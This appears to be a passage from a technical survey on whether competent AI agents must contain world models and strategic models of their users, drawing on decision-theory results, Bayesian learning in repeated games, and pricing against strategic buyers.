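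Rare events are an exception. If one customer in 100 responds to a discount by leaving the shop, the error bound for $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 50$ is 0.021, about twice the probability of leaving. An agent this competent could still behave as if no customer ever left.

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps. With goals of depth 10, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the least experienced agents and 0.066 for the most experienced. With depth 600, the errors fell to 0.155 and 0.031. Deeper goals hardly helped with the least experienced agents, presumably because they had so little knowledge to extract.

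Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes $\delta = 1$ and the theorem's bound infinite. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. But Richens and colleagues had built these agents to learn an explicit world model and plan with it. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment is good evidence that an outsider can extract one from behaviour. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model ends up with an implicit one. The evidence for that here is the theorem.

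### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound rules nothing out at $n = 1$, which could have been a weakness of the proof. Richens and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem about myopic agents, whose goals concern only what happens right after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal for every goal of this kind, its policy implies no bound on any transition probability.

The proof relies on the fact that an optimal myopic agent only needs to know which action is most likely to bring about the desired outcome. In another environment where all actions have identical effects, every action is tied for best, so the same policy is optimal there too, whatever the probabilities are. Each probability could therefore be anything between 0 and 1, and the policy can't be used to narrow it down.

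Even a myopic policy contains comparisons between actions. If the agent offers a discount whenever its goal is an immediate sale, then a discount must work at least as well as the alternatives. If the payoff of one alternative is already known, the comparison also limits the probability of the user's response. In Cursor's simplified rewards for code suggestions, for example, making no suggestion earns exactly 0, so an optimal policy reveals whether the user's chance of accepting is above or below 25%. Fully myopic training is therefore enough to require a user model that is strategic, though very coarse.

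Myopia removes the pressure to get the probabilities right in detail. A myopic system has to identify which output works best on the user now, but it can do this without estimating how often that output works or predicting what state it leaves the user in.

### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often randomise, and they rarely see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

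An agent that randomises must have a failure rate below one half. The reason is that an agent could toss a coin between the two banners. It would then succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, and its choices would contain no information about the customer. Below one half, the agent has to favour the likelier alternative whenever the gap is large, and the investigator looks for the point where its preference changes. With $m$ trials and $L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$, the error is at most

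$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}.$$

For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and 250 trials (a goal of depth 501), the error bound is about 0.046, compared with 0.033 for an agent that doesn't randomise. The error still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. Randomising makes the guarantee looser, but it doesn't let an agent avoid learning about its environment.

The same bound holds if the agent gets only partial or noisy observations of the state, or even if all states look the same to it. This is possible because the goals in the proof have no deadline. The agent only has to choose its first action intelligently, and for that it needs to know which alternative is more likely. After that it can act at random, and it will eventually reach the right state and take the right action as many times as the goal requires.

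Limited observability alone therefore doesn't invalidate the result, but Cifuentes gives two reasons for caution. First, the goals refer to the true state of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, and all states looked the same, the best policy wouldn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover them from it. Second, if the agent also had to be quick, acting at random would no longer be optimal, and the result might fail.

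Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough when the agent doesn't randomise. Suppose a customer buys with probability 0.7, and a perfect agent has to choose between aiming for ten sales in a row and aiming for some number of refusals in a row. Ten sales have a probability of 0.028. Two refusals have a probability of 0.09, so the agent chooses them over the sales, but three have a probability of 0.027, so it chooses the sales. From these two choices alone, one can infer that the customer's probability of buying is between 0.698 and 0.755. As long as the failure rate is below one half, the error with goals of this form shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, which is faster than in the original theorem.

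### A customer as part of the environment

If a customer met these assumptions, the theorem would apply to the customer as to any other part of the environment. If an agent could achieve goals of depth 500 with $\delta = 0.1$, its policy would have to encode the probability of each customer response to every offer, to within about 0.03. However, a pricing program fails several of the assumptions.

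A pricing system has one goal, such as revenue, and nobody can ask it to sell exactly six jackets out of 20. Suppose it can charge $10 or $8 and maximises only the expected revenue from the next sale. If it charges $10, an investigator learns that ten times the probability of a sale at $10 is at least eight times the probability of a sale at $8. This holds if the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, and also if they are 0.05 and 0.06, so the choice doesn't reveal whether half of the customers would pay $10 or only a twentieth. The theorem's method extracts a detailed model by giving the same agent many different goals.

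Richens and colleagues note that their proof needs only a fairly small set of goals, and that other sets of tasks would probably work too. A personal assistant that handles thousands of different requests about the same user is much closer to the agent in their proof than a pricing program is, even if the assistant's makers think of it as doing one job.

Customers also learn. Someone who gets a discount every week will start to wait for it, so the probability of buying at full price falls over time and the environment is no longer stationary. The usual remedy is to include the customer's memory in the state. If her response depends on which of her last ten visits included a discount, each original state splits into $2^{10}$, or 1,024, new ones, and the probabilities are constant again.

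The proof applies only to customers who forget, because it requires the agent to return to the same state repeatedly. A customer who remembers only her last ten visits can be brought back to any earlier state in ten visits. If the shop once cheated her and she never forgets it, no sequence of actions can return her to her state before that. A customer who remembers everything never returns to any earlier state. The proof is harder still to apply if she is also trying to predict the program, because her behaviour then depends on what she expects it to do.

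The program cannot observe her memory either. By Cifuentes's result, this would not matter if the program's goals referred to her actual state of mind, but a shop sets goals in terms of sales and clicks, which it can observe. To meet those goals well, a program probably has to predict sales and clicks, but it may not need to distinguish between states of mind that lead to the same behaviour. Cifuentes leaves open how much anyone could recover in that case.

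### One goal under changing conditions

Competence at a single goal can be enough to imply that an agent has a model of its surroundings, if those surroundings change. Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision in pursuit of one fixed objective, but has to make it well under many different conditions. The agent is told what has changed and must adapt without further training. The changes are interventions, which force some variable in the environment to a particular value or transform it in some other way.

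"Robust agents learn causal world models" (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent decides optimally under every mixture of local changes to the variables in its environment, its decisions determine the full causal structure behind its payoff, including causes it can't observe. This holds for almost all environments of the kind the paper studies. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong, with an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall. In one example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have had a new treatment. To keep making good decisions without experimenting on the patients, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

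Adapting to interventions on the environment requires more knowledge than pursuing many goals in a fixed environment. Richens and colleagues give the example of two variables that change at the same time. An agent can plan well without knowing which one causes the other, as long as nothing intervenes on either one.

The proof in the 2024 paper assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the environment that determines its payoff. Some users who react to the agent still fit this assumption. Suppose a program sets a shop's prices, and each customer arrives with a fixed maximum price in mind and buys if the shop charges less. The program's price doesn't change that maximum, so a single sale fits the assumption. If the program could price well through recessions, new competitors and changes of fashion without retraining, it would have to contain a causal model of what customers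 are willing to pay. Together with the price, that model predicts who will buy.

The assumption fails once prices change what people are willing to pay, for example when people take a high price as a sign of quality or learn to wait for frequent sales. Richens and Everitt expect their theorems to extend to such cases, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, but they don't prove this. The theorems also require robustness without retraining, which excludes many commercial systems. A company that can release a newly trained model every two hours, as Cursor does, has much less need for one that can already handle every change.

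### When the assumptions fail

If a system doesn't meet one of these assumptions, the theorem no longer proves that it contains a model of its user, though the system may still have one. For instance, the myopic theorem shows that an optimal myopic agent doesn't need the transition probabilities. A myopic agent might have them anyway, because its developers built it from a language model trained on a lot of text about shopping.

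Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, make the same distinction for agents that are competent at only some goals. They think this is true of all realistic agents, and they prove that even a slightly imperfect agent, if it acts only on its goal and the current state, will exceed any failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. So they test one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that isolate a single transition, and $\delta$ is below one half, its policy determines that transition's probability with an error of at most

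$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P).$$

The first term vanishes as the goals get deeper, but the second remains, at about 0.03 for $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$.

In a demonstration, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at maze transitions that had passed this test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but when its task was to write on the paper, it often got stuck walking in circles. Lu and colleagues make no claim about the agent's model of the failed transitions, because bad performance can come from bad planning as well as a wrong model.

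Llama-2 70B predicted its opponent's moves well at rock, paper, scissors but played badly. An investigator who looked only at its moves could easily conclude that it had no model of the opponent. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of their procedure and note that probes of a network's internal activations might succeed where it fails.

For a pricing program, the test used by Lu and colleagues could in principle show that the program has an accurate model of how customers respond to discounts, but it would not show what the program has learned about their response to anything else. The investigator has to know the true probability beforehand, or have a good estimate of it, which means measuring the customers' responses separately. Lu and colleagues prove that this outside check is necessary. If an agent is bad at a set of goals, it is always possible to construct a false model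 of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An auditor who assumed the program was competent could therefore derive a detailed but wrong account of what it had learned about its users.

### Recoverable information and its use

Even where the theorem applies, an outsider may be able to recover information from a policy that the system itself does not represent or use. For example, an agent could look up its moves in a table that contains only the best opening move for every goal, worked out in advance by someone else. This agent would pass every test of competence, and an investigator could recover the probability that a customer buys, but nothing in the agent would predict what a customer will do. Richens and colleagues accept this, and say they prove that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

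No physical system could store the table's separate answer for each goal, because by Cifuentes's count the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A trained network has to compress the answers somehow, and estimating how likely each outcome is would be an efficient way to do it. A competent network therefore plausibly represents these probabilities in some form, though this argument does not prove it.

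The probabilities recovered by the procedure of Richens and colleagues also have to come from the agent, because the procedure's only input is the agent's choices among goals that somebody could write without knowing anything about the customer. With probes, there is a real worry that the investigator supplied the information.

How much the objection matters depends on the purpose. It matters a lot for inspection, because the theorem doesn't indicate where in a network the information is or whether it takes a form that anyone could recognise. Researchers still have to intervene on the activations to find out whether the network uses the information.

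Whether an agent's information about people is in a neat internal model or spread over millions of table entries matters much less for removing it. If developers deleted all of the agent's information about how people respond, so that nobody could recover the probabilities from its choices, then by the theorem the agent would have to fail at some of the goals in the proof, however the information had been stored. A system therefore can't be kept ignorant of people and still be competent at a wide range of long-term goals that involve them. These theorems don't rule out a competent system that is ignorant of people if it has one goal, looks one step ahead, or works on things that people don't affect.

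## Two players who learn to predict each other

The theorems about world models don't cover a customer who remembers every visit and tries to guess what a shop's pricing program will do next, because her behaviour keeps changing as she learns. In game theory, *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) addresses this situation. It proves that players who each try to learn what the others are doing will eventually predict them correctly, provided that their initial beliefs don't rule out the truth.

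### From private beliefs to equilibrium

In the two-player version, the players repeat the same game infinitely many times, discount future payoffs, and see each other's actions. A strategy specifies an action, or probabilities for several actions, after every possible history. Each player starts with probabilities for the strategies the other might be using, updates them by Bayes' rule after every round, and follows the strategy with the highest expected payoff. The players know their own payoffs but not each other's. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that knowing the other's payoffs wouldn't help, because neither player assumes that the other is playing well.

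The remaining condition is that the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is using. Kalai and Lehrer show that both will then eventually predict the rest of the game as accurately as anyone likes, and that their play will approach a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game in the following sense. For any margin $\varepsilon$, play from some point on will closely resemble an equilibrium in which neither player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies.

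The proof has two steps, and the first is about prediction. Let $\mu(h)$ be the true probability of a history $h$, and $\hat\mu(h)$ the probability that one player gives it. If this player initially gave the other's true strategy a probability of $w$, then $\hat\mu(h)$ is at least $w\,\mu(h)$, because the true strategy alone contributes that much. It follows that

$$\ln\frac{\mu(h)}{\hat\mu(h)} \le \ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

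On average, the left side equals the player's total forecasting error so far. The error in one round is $\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, where $p(a)$ is the true probability of action $a$ and $q(a)$ is the forecast. The expected total error therefore never exceeds $\ln(1/w)$, even in an infinite game. If $w$ is one in a thousand, the limit is 6.9. Giving a probability of 0.5 to an action whose true probability is 0.9 produces an error of 0.37, so on average the player makes that mistake in fewer than 19 rounds.

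David Blackwell and Lester Dubins had proved a stronger result in 1962, which covers forecasts of the entire future as well as the next round. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, stress that it doesn't require a stationary environment. The other player can keep learning, as long as the first player gave some probability to a strategy that includes that way of learning. But the bound limits only the total error, not when the errors happen, so a rival who plans a surprise for day 1,000 can still cause an error that day.

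In the second step, each player's plan is optimal given their beliefs, and their beliefs about what will actually happen are now accurate. They may still be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently, since they never test those beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer solve this problem by constructing a second pair of strategies that leads to the same play, but in which each player would react to a deviation as the other expects. Neither player could gain much by deviating from that pair, so it is an approximate equilibrium. The players' behaviour is therefore indistinguishable from equilibrium behaviour, though their real strategies may not be in equilibrium.

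### Two petrol stations

Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and every morning each owner sets a high or a low price. If both prices are high, each station earns 3, and if both are low, each earns 1. If only one price is low, that station earns 5 and the other earns 0. A low price earns more on any single day, whatever the other owner charges, but both owners earn more when both prices are high than when both are low. A pricing program could replace either owner, and the other owner would then be its user.

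Each owner believes that the other will either charge the high price until some unknown date and the low price from then on, or never undercut first. Each also expects the other to respond to any undercutting by charging the low price forever. Suppose both assign a 10% probability to the other never undercutting first. They spread the remaining 90% over possible dates so that, if the other is going to undercut first at some point and hasn't yet, there is a 10% chance of it happening each day.

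On the first morning, each owner therefore sees a 9% risk that the other will undercut. With a discount factor of 0.9, undercutting immediately has an expected value of about 13.6, compared with about 14.7 for waiting a day and then undercutting. Each day without undercutting raises the probability of "never", which reaches 48% after 20 days and 96% after 50. Waiting another day therefore remains the better choice, and neither owner ever undercuts. Each follows the strategy to which the other initially gave a 10% probability. Each owner's forecasting errors add up to $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, which is the maximum the bound allows.

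The theorem guarantees that the owners will come to predict each other, but which equilibrium they reach depends on the beliefs they held before the first day. An owner who is almost sure that the rival will undercut on day 30 does best to undercut on day 29, and from day 30 both charge the low price forever, as both expect. Low prices every day are also an equilibrium.

In this example, the owners' beliefs automatically contain a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the best response to any mixture of these strategies is another strategy of the same kind, so whatever the owners believe about the date, neither does anything the other thought impossible. But the set of strategies is tiny. If one owner cut prices only on Sundays, the second owner would conclude on the first Sunday that high prices were gone forever. When the first owner raised prices again on Monday, the second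 would see an event they had given a probability of zero. Updating by Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero, so the second owner could not use it to decide what to believe next.

### Why the truth is hard to include

Meulemans and colleagues show why it is hard to solve this problem by giving some probability to many more strategies. Suppose the first player's best strategy is missing from the list of strategies the second player considers possible. If the second player adds it, their beliefs change, and so may their own best strategy, which may now be missing from the first player's list. If the first player adds that strategy, their own best strategy can change again. The players need lists that already contain every best response to beliefs about those same lists.

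In 1997 and 2005, John Nachbar proved that for many games, no such lists can also meet some natural conditions. Matching pennies shows the difficulty. Two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match, while the second wins if they differ. If neither player's strategy involves randomness and the first learns to predict the second, the first wins every round. The second is then responding badly, because showing the other side would win. The same argument applies with the roles reversed, so the players can't both predict correctly and both respond well.

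Wyeth and colleagues summarise the general result as four properties that a set of strategies can't combine in such games:

- players with beliefs over the set learn to predict each other;
- the set still contains a strategy after simple changes, such as swapping the names of two actions;
- for every strategy that randomises, the set has a deterministic one that always picks an action to which the first gives at least some fixed probability;
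- each player always has a nearly best response within the set.

The petrol stations escape because undercutting is the best choice on any single day, whatever the other station does.

In *Impossibility of predicting*, Foster and Young (2001) found very simple games in which players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium. They added a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, to each payoff. A rational player randomises only when two actions have exactly the same expected value, and after this change the probability of an exact tie is zero. So the players don't randomise, which rules out much of what seems to be the solution to matching pennies. They still either fail to predict each other or see what the other will do and pass up the chance to exploit it.

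How much this matters for a program and its user depends on how opposed their interests are. In 2022, the economist Thomas Norman showed that Nachbar's contradiction often disappears if players have to predict and respond well only along the actual course of play. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) uses Norman's test, which compares two payoffs for each player. The first is what the player gets by fixing a single action, if the other player then chooses whichever of their own best responses is worst for the player. The second is the lowest payoff to which an opponent could hold the player. The contradiction persists in games where the first payoff is smaller than the second for every player.

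In matching pennies, where a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a player who always shows heads can be held to 0, while one who randomises evenly averages ½ whatever the opponent does, so the game fails the test. At the petrol stations, an owner who always undercuts gets 1, which is also the lowest payoff the rival can force on them, so the game passes. A game between a shop and a customer who both gain from a sale would usually pass too. Nachbar's contradiction is therefore most serious in games of pure conflict, where a player can secure the equilibrium result without modelling the other. Passing the test doesn't guarantee the grain of truth, however, so Kang has to assume it separately.

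### An oracle for mutual prediction

If both players are computer programs, each could try to predict the other by running its code. The first program would then simulate the second, which would simulate the first, and so on without end. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed stopping this regress with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs $A$ greater than $p$?" The program may itself consult the oracle.

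A contrary program could ask the oracle whether the program is more likely to output $A$ or $B$, and then output the other one. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly $p$, which is $1/2$ here. If the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program outputs $A$ half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this device in a 2016 conference paper to construct a large set of strategies that contains its own best responses. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike calls the result a formal solution to the grain of truth problem. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, later concluded that the conference paper had not correctly stated and proved a solution to the original problem, and they supplied one. Their set contains every strategy that a computer could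 follow, along with the best responses to all reasonable beliefs about the set. If all players hold such beliefs, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. In matching pennies, for example, very impatient players end up choosing heads and tails about equally often, although Bayesian reasoning does not require them to randomise.

Nachbar's result does not apply to the set because it contains random strategies that no deterministic strategy in the set can imitate. Foster and Young's result does not apply because the payoffs must be computable, which rules out adding arbitrary real numbers to them, and because the oracle's random answers can make two expected values exactly equal.

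Wyeth and colleagues also cover players who don't know what game they are in, or even that other players exist. Ordinary Bayesian players can get stuck here because they may consider experiments too dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes players try things they would otherwise avoid, and their strategies approach an equilibrium.

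All of these strategies are limit-computable, meaning a computer can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is, so the strategies are useful in proofs but not as a basis for products. A more serious difficulty is that every player must use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people in general, but suggest it might be more reasonable for people who share a culture. A pricing program and its customer have no obvious equivalent of a shared oracle.

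They may not need one, because the circularity arises only if the customer is also predicting the program. Someone who buys petrol whenever the tank is nearly empty, or waits for a discount of at least 10%, follows a simple rule that a broad enough set of computable strategies would contain. The program can have a grain of truth about such a person without working out what the person thinks about the program. Most users of most systems probably behave more like this than like a poker opponent.

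### Agents that also predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues have each agent predict its own actions as well as everyone else's. A conventional Bayesian agent has beliefs about an environment and treats its own choices as coming from outside that environment, whereas their "embedded" agent has beliefs about whole universes that include itself. It can therefore learn that another agent resembles it, perhaps because both are copies of the same model, and treat its own choice as evidence about what the other will do.

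Suppose both petrol stations install the same pricing program and compete for one day. A conventional agent sets the low price because that earns more whatever the other does. An embedded agent that identifies its rival as a copy predicts that both will choose the same price. It keeps its price high because the payoff is 3 if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. Philosophers call this reasoning evidential decision theory and disagree about whether it is rational.

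Meulemans and colleagues define a new kind of equilibrium for these agents, in which each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs about itself, the others and the similarities between them. They prove that embedded agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth approach such an equilibrium. As an alternative to the reflective oracle, they also construct a universal predictor that can reason about worlds containing agents that use the same predictor. The predictor gives more weight to simpler explanations, and a world with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents. These agents are therefore inclined from the start to expect others to resemble them.

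That expectation is reasonable when copies of one program play each other, as in self-play, but riskier with a human user. A program that predicted a customer by computing what it would do in her place could be badly wrong about her. By the first step of Kalai and Lehrer's proof, it would correct the error only if it had also given some probability to customers being nothing like it.

### Reactions that nobody tests

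Even with perfect monitoring, a player sees what the other does only in situations that occur. Suppose a shop's program charges $10 and one regular customer buys on half of her visits, which brings in an average of $5 per visit. The program predicts that at $8 she would buy on 60% of visits, for an average of $4.80, so it stays at $10. In fact she would buy on 90% of them, and the shop would make $7.20 per visit. The program predicts her behavior at $10 perfectly, but because it never charges $8, it never sees evidence that its forecast for that price is wrong.

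Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described this kind of outcome in 1993 as a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player responds optimally to beliefs that the observed play never contradicts. This matters a great deal for strategic user models because the wrong forecast is about how the user reacts to the system's own output. A long record of accurate predictions shows only that the forecasts are right for outputs the system has used. The usual solution is to experiment, which reinforcement learning does by design, at least early in training. A few weeks at $8 would soon reveal the program's mistake.

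When players can't monitor each other well, they can also be wrong about their current situation. Suppose a supplier charges $10 for a product that costs $6.50 to make, and sells 40 units a week, earning $140. It thinks that demand has slumped to 80 units and that its only rival also charges $10. In fact demand is 120, and the rival, whose costs are lower, secretly charges $9 and gets two thirds of the orders. The supplier doesn't cut its own price to $9 because it expects that would win two thirds of 80 orders and earn only about $133. But the cut would actually match the rival's price, so the supplier would get half of the 120 orders and earn $150.

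The supplier sells 40 units every week, as it expected. Kalai and Lehrer call this a subjective equilibrium. When players know their own payoffs and see every action, a subjective equilibrium produces the same play as some Nash equilibrium. Without that information it may not, as in this case, where the supplier responds badly to what its rival is actually doing. A recommender that records only clicks is in a similar position if it can't tell a user who enjoyed a video from one who left it running in an empty room.

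### A new user every time

Kalai and Lehrer's players can learn about one opponent for as long as they need. Many systems interact with each user only once, or can't recognise returning users. In the 1990s, Matthew Jackson and Kalai studied this situation as "recurring games". Each round has new players, who can see some public information about earlier rounds. Players are uncertain at first how common each type of player is, but over successive rounds, players' forecasts of the public information become correct. Under further conditions, later groups play roughly as if they had known the mix of types from the start.

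In Jackson and Kalai's setup, new players replace everyone in each round. A shop's program stays while its customers change, but it can learn the same thing. Suppose 70% of the tourists who visit a souvenir shop would pay up to $12 for a mug, and the other 30% would pay up to $8. Charging $12 brings in an average of $8.40 per visitor, and charging $8 brings in $8. After enough visitors, the program finds that $12 is the better price. It then has an accurate strategic user model, because it can predict how tourists in general will respond to each price, but it can't tell whether the next one will leave without buying.

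If the same people came back every week and the program could recognise them, it could learn each person's type and charge accordingly, for an average of $10.80. But customers would then have a reason to hide their type, since if they refuse to buy at $12 for a few weeks, the program may classify them as people who will pay only $8. A tourist who is leaving tomorrow gains nothing by refusing a price she is willing to pay.

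### How patient the players must be

Observing the same person for years makes little difference to a player who doesn't care about the future. At the petrol stations, the discount factor at which the future starts to matter is easy to work out. Suppose the rival keeps its price high until someone undercuts, and then charges the low price forever. An owner who never undercuts earns 3 every day, which is worth $3/(1-\delta)$ in total. One who undercuts today earns 5 once and 1 on every later day. Keeping the price high is at least as good if

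$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which simplifies to $\delta \ge \tfrac12$. In general, if $T$ is the payoff for undercutting, $R$ the payoff when both prices are high and $P$ the payoff when both are low, the threshold is $(T-R)/(T-P)$.

A low chance of meeting again has the same effect as impatience. If a payoff keeps 99% of its value from one round to the next but there is only a 40% chance of another round, the effective discount factor is about 0.40, and undercutting is the better choice.

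Slow detection raises the threshold. If the rival takes $k$ days to notice the low price, the undercutter earns 5 on each of those days, and the condition becomes $\delta^k \ge \tfrac12$. With a week's delay, $\delta$ must be at least 0.906 instead of 0.5. Poor observability therefore has much the same effect as a short horizon, because it delays the other player's reaction.

The petrol stations are an example of the folk theorem from game theory. If players are patient enough, a repeated game has an equilibrium for almost any combination of average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on them. Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion that play approaches an equilibrium therefore narrows down the outcome very little for patient players. Predicting the outcome requires knowing what the players expect of each other.

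At the other extreme, a myopic player has a discount factor of zero. Such an owner undercuts every day and needs no information about the rival. In rock, paper, scissors, a myopic player can profit from predicting the opponent's next move, but the opponent can't react to the player's move because both move at once. A myopic shop can benefit from predicting its customer's reaction, because the customer sees the price before deciding whether to buy.

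Kang derives a similar split for agents built from language models. Under his assumptions, an agent that predicts only its opponent's next action and responds to that will settle into an equilibrium of the single round. For the petrol stations, this means low prices forever. To sustain high prices, an agent has to infer its opponent's whole strategy and compare long-term plans. Kang tested this by having copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small reasoning model, play each other in five repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about marketing promotions. He reports that the results matched the theory.

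### Whether training starts this kind of learning

In the experiment with Qwen, the successful agents followed a procedure that Kang supplied. They drew a guess about the opponent's strategy from their current beliefs, worked out a good plan against it, and acted on that plan. Kalai and Lehrer's players likewise begin the game with beliefs about the other's entire strategy, a correct rule for updating them, and the ability to optimise. The theorem describes where this kind of learning leads, but it gives no reason to think that a system trained to set prices will start to learn this way.

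Kang argues that ordinary language models already come close, because many studies find that they treat the examples in a prompt roughly as a Bayesian would treat evidence. But he also cites experiments in which models acted inconsistently with their own stated probabilities, so his proof assumes only that they sample from their beliefs and respond well in the long run. GPT-5.4 had trouble inferring its opponent's expectations in the hide-and-seek game of Xie and colleagues, which is a reason to doubt the claim about Bayesian reasoning too.

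Meulemans and colleagues are sceptical that current training methods produce such players. Standard reinforcement learning repeats what earned a reward before, which works if the world stays the same but works poorly when other players are changing too. Language models are first trained to predict, an ability Kalai and Lehrer's players need. In the usual training that follows, however, developers use the predictor only as a starting point for a policy, not to forecast how the other players will change.

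Training can still produce a system that learns about its opponents if its rewards depend on doing so. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes agents trained on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a mix of learning agents like themselves and opponents that followed simple fixed rules. The agents learned to work out during a game what sort of opponent they had, without any change to their networks, and came to cooperate with each other. To check that this inference led to the cooperation, the researchers ran one comparison in which each agent was told at the start which opponent it faced, and another in which it trained against a single other learner. They argue that without a variety of opponents, an agent has no incentive to develop a general way of learning about them.

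A pricing program that trains against one rival can do well with a fixed response to that rival's habits, even with years of training and data on every price. It benefits from learning to interpret its rivals' behaviour only if it faces several kinds of rival that require different prices and must use that behaviour to tell them apart.

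## A patient user facing a system that learns

A pricing program might sell the same buyer one item in each of two rounds. To find the most she will pay, it halves the range of possible values, which runs from 0 to 1. The first price is 0.5. If she buys, the second price is 0.75, and if she refuses, it is 0.25.

The buyer values each item at 0.8 and knows how the program works. If she buys at 0.5, she gains 0.3 now and 0.05 in the second round. If she refuses, she gains nothing now but 0.55 later. With a discount factor of $\delta$, refusing is better when

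$$0.55\,\delta > 0.3 + 0.05\,\delta,$$

that is, when $\delta$ exceeds 0.6. The program then earns 0.25 in total. It would have earned 1.25 from a buyer who accepted every price below her value, and 1 by charging 0.5 twice and learning nothing.

This program has a strategic user model, because it predicts how the buyer will respond to each price. But the model treats her response as a fact about her tastes. To avoid the loss, the program must also account for how she responds to the rule that sets prices from her purchases. The players in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem can do this because they hold beliefs about each other's entire strategy. Simpler programs can sometimes avoid the loss without such beliefs.

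### Selling to an impatient buyer

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies this problem because it arises in online advertising. When someone opens a web page, an automated exchange auctions the advertising space to advertisers' computers. A fair number of these auctions attract only one bidder, and in those, the publisher's income depends on the minimum price. The same advertiser may buy thousands of spaces a day.

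Ordinary learning algorithms do badly against a patient user. If an advertiser accepts only very low prices, higher prices earn nothing, and the algorithm soon stops offering them. It still scores well on the usual measure, because no other fixed price would have earned much more from an advertiser who behaved that way. Algorithms that score better on this measure lower their prices sooner.

Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what an honest buyer would have paid. If $v$ is the buyer's value, which may vary, and $p^*$ is the best fixed price, the strategic regret over $T$ rounds is

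$$T\,p^*\Pr(v \ge p^*) - \text{revenue},$$

where the revenue comes from a buyer who has studied the algorithm and responds in whatever way suits her best. They assume that the seller announces the algorithm beforehand and does not discount future revenue, while the buyer does discount. This is plausible in advertising, where a shoe shop wants to reach someone who looked at its shoes an hour ago, not last month. The buyer's patience enters through her effective horizon, $H = 1 + \delta + \dots + \delta^{T-1}$. In a long game this is about 10 rounds if $\delta = 0.9$ and 100 if $\delta = 0.99$.

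Their simplest algorithm starts at the highest possible price, multiplies it by a factor $\beta$ slightly below 1 after each refusal, and never raises it. In a long game, buying at price $p$ from now on is worth $(v-p)/(1-\delta)$ to a buyer with a fixed value. Waiting one more round is worth $\delta(v-\beta p)/(1-\delta)$. She therefore starts buying when

$$p \le \frac{v(1-\delta)}{1-\beta\delta}.$$

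For 10,000 rounds, the recommended $\beta$ is 100/101. A buyer with a value of 0.8 then starts buying at a price of about 0.73 if $\delta = 0.9$, 0.40 if $\delta = 0.99$, and 0.07 if $\delta = 0.999$. The most patient of these buyers refuses more than 260 offers before she buys.

Another of their algorithms handles a buyer whose value changes from round to round. It alternates between testing a set of prices and charging the one that earned most in the tests. The buyer has no reason to lie outside the tests, since her choices there do not affect later prices. She does have a reason to lie during the tests, but each lie means missing a purchase she wanted, so longer tests make lying less attractive. The seller uses the tests both to estimate her values and to discourage her from misleading it.

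Later work reduced the loss. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) presented a nearly optimal algorithm designed to deter the buyer from refusing prices below her value. *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019) reports an algorithm for a buyer with a fixed value and a fixed discount factor below 1. Its regret over $T$ rounds grows only in proportion to $\log\log T$, which is still below 3 when $T$ is a million.

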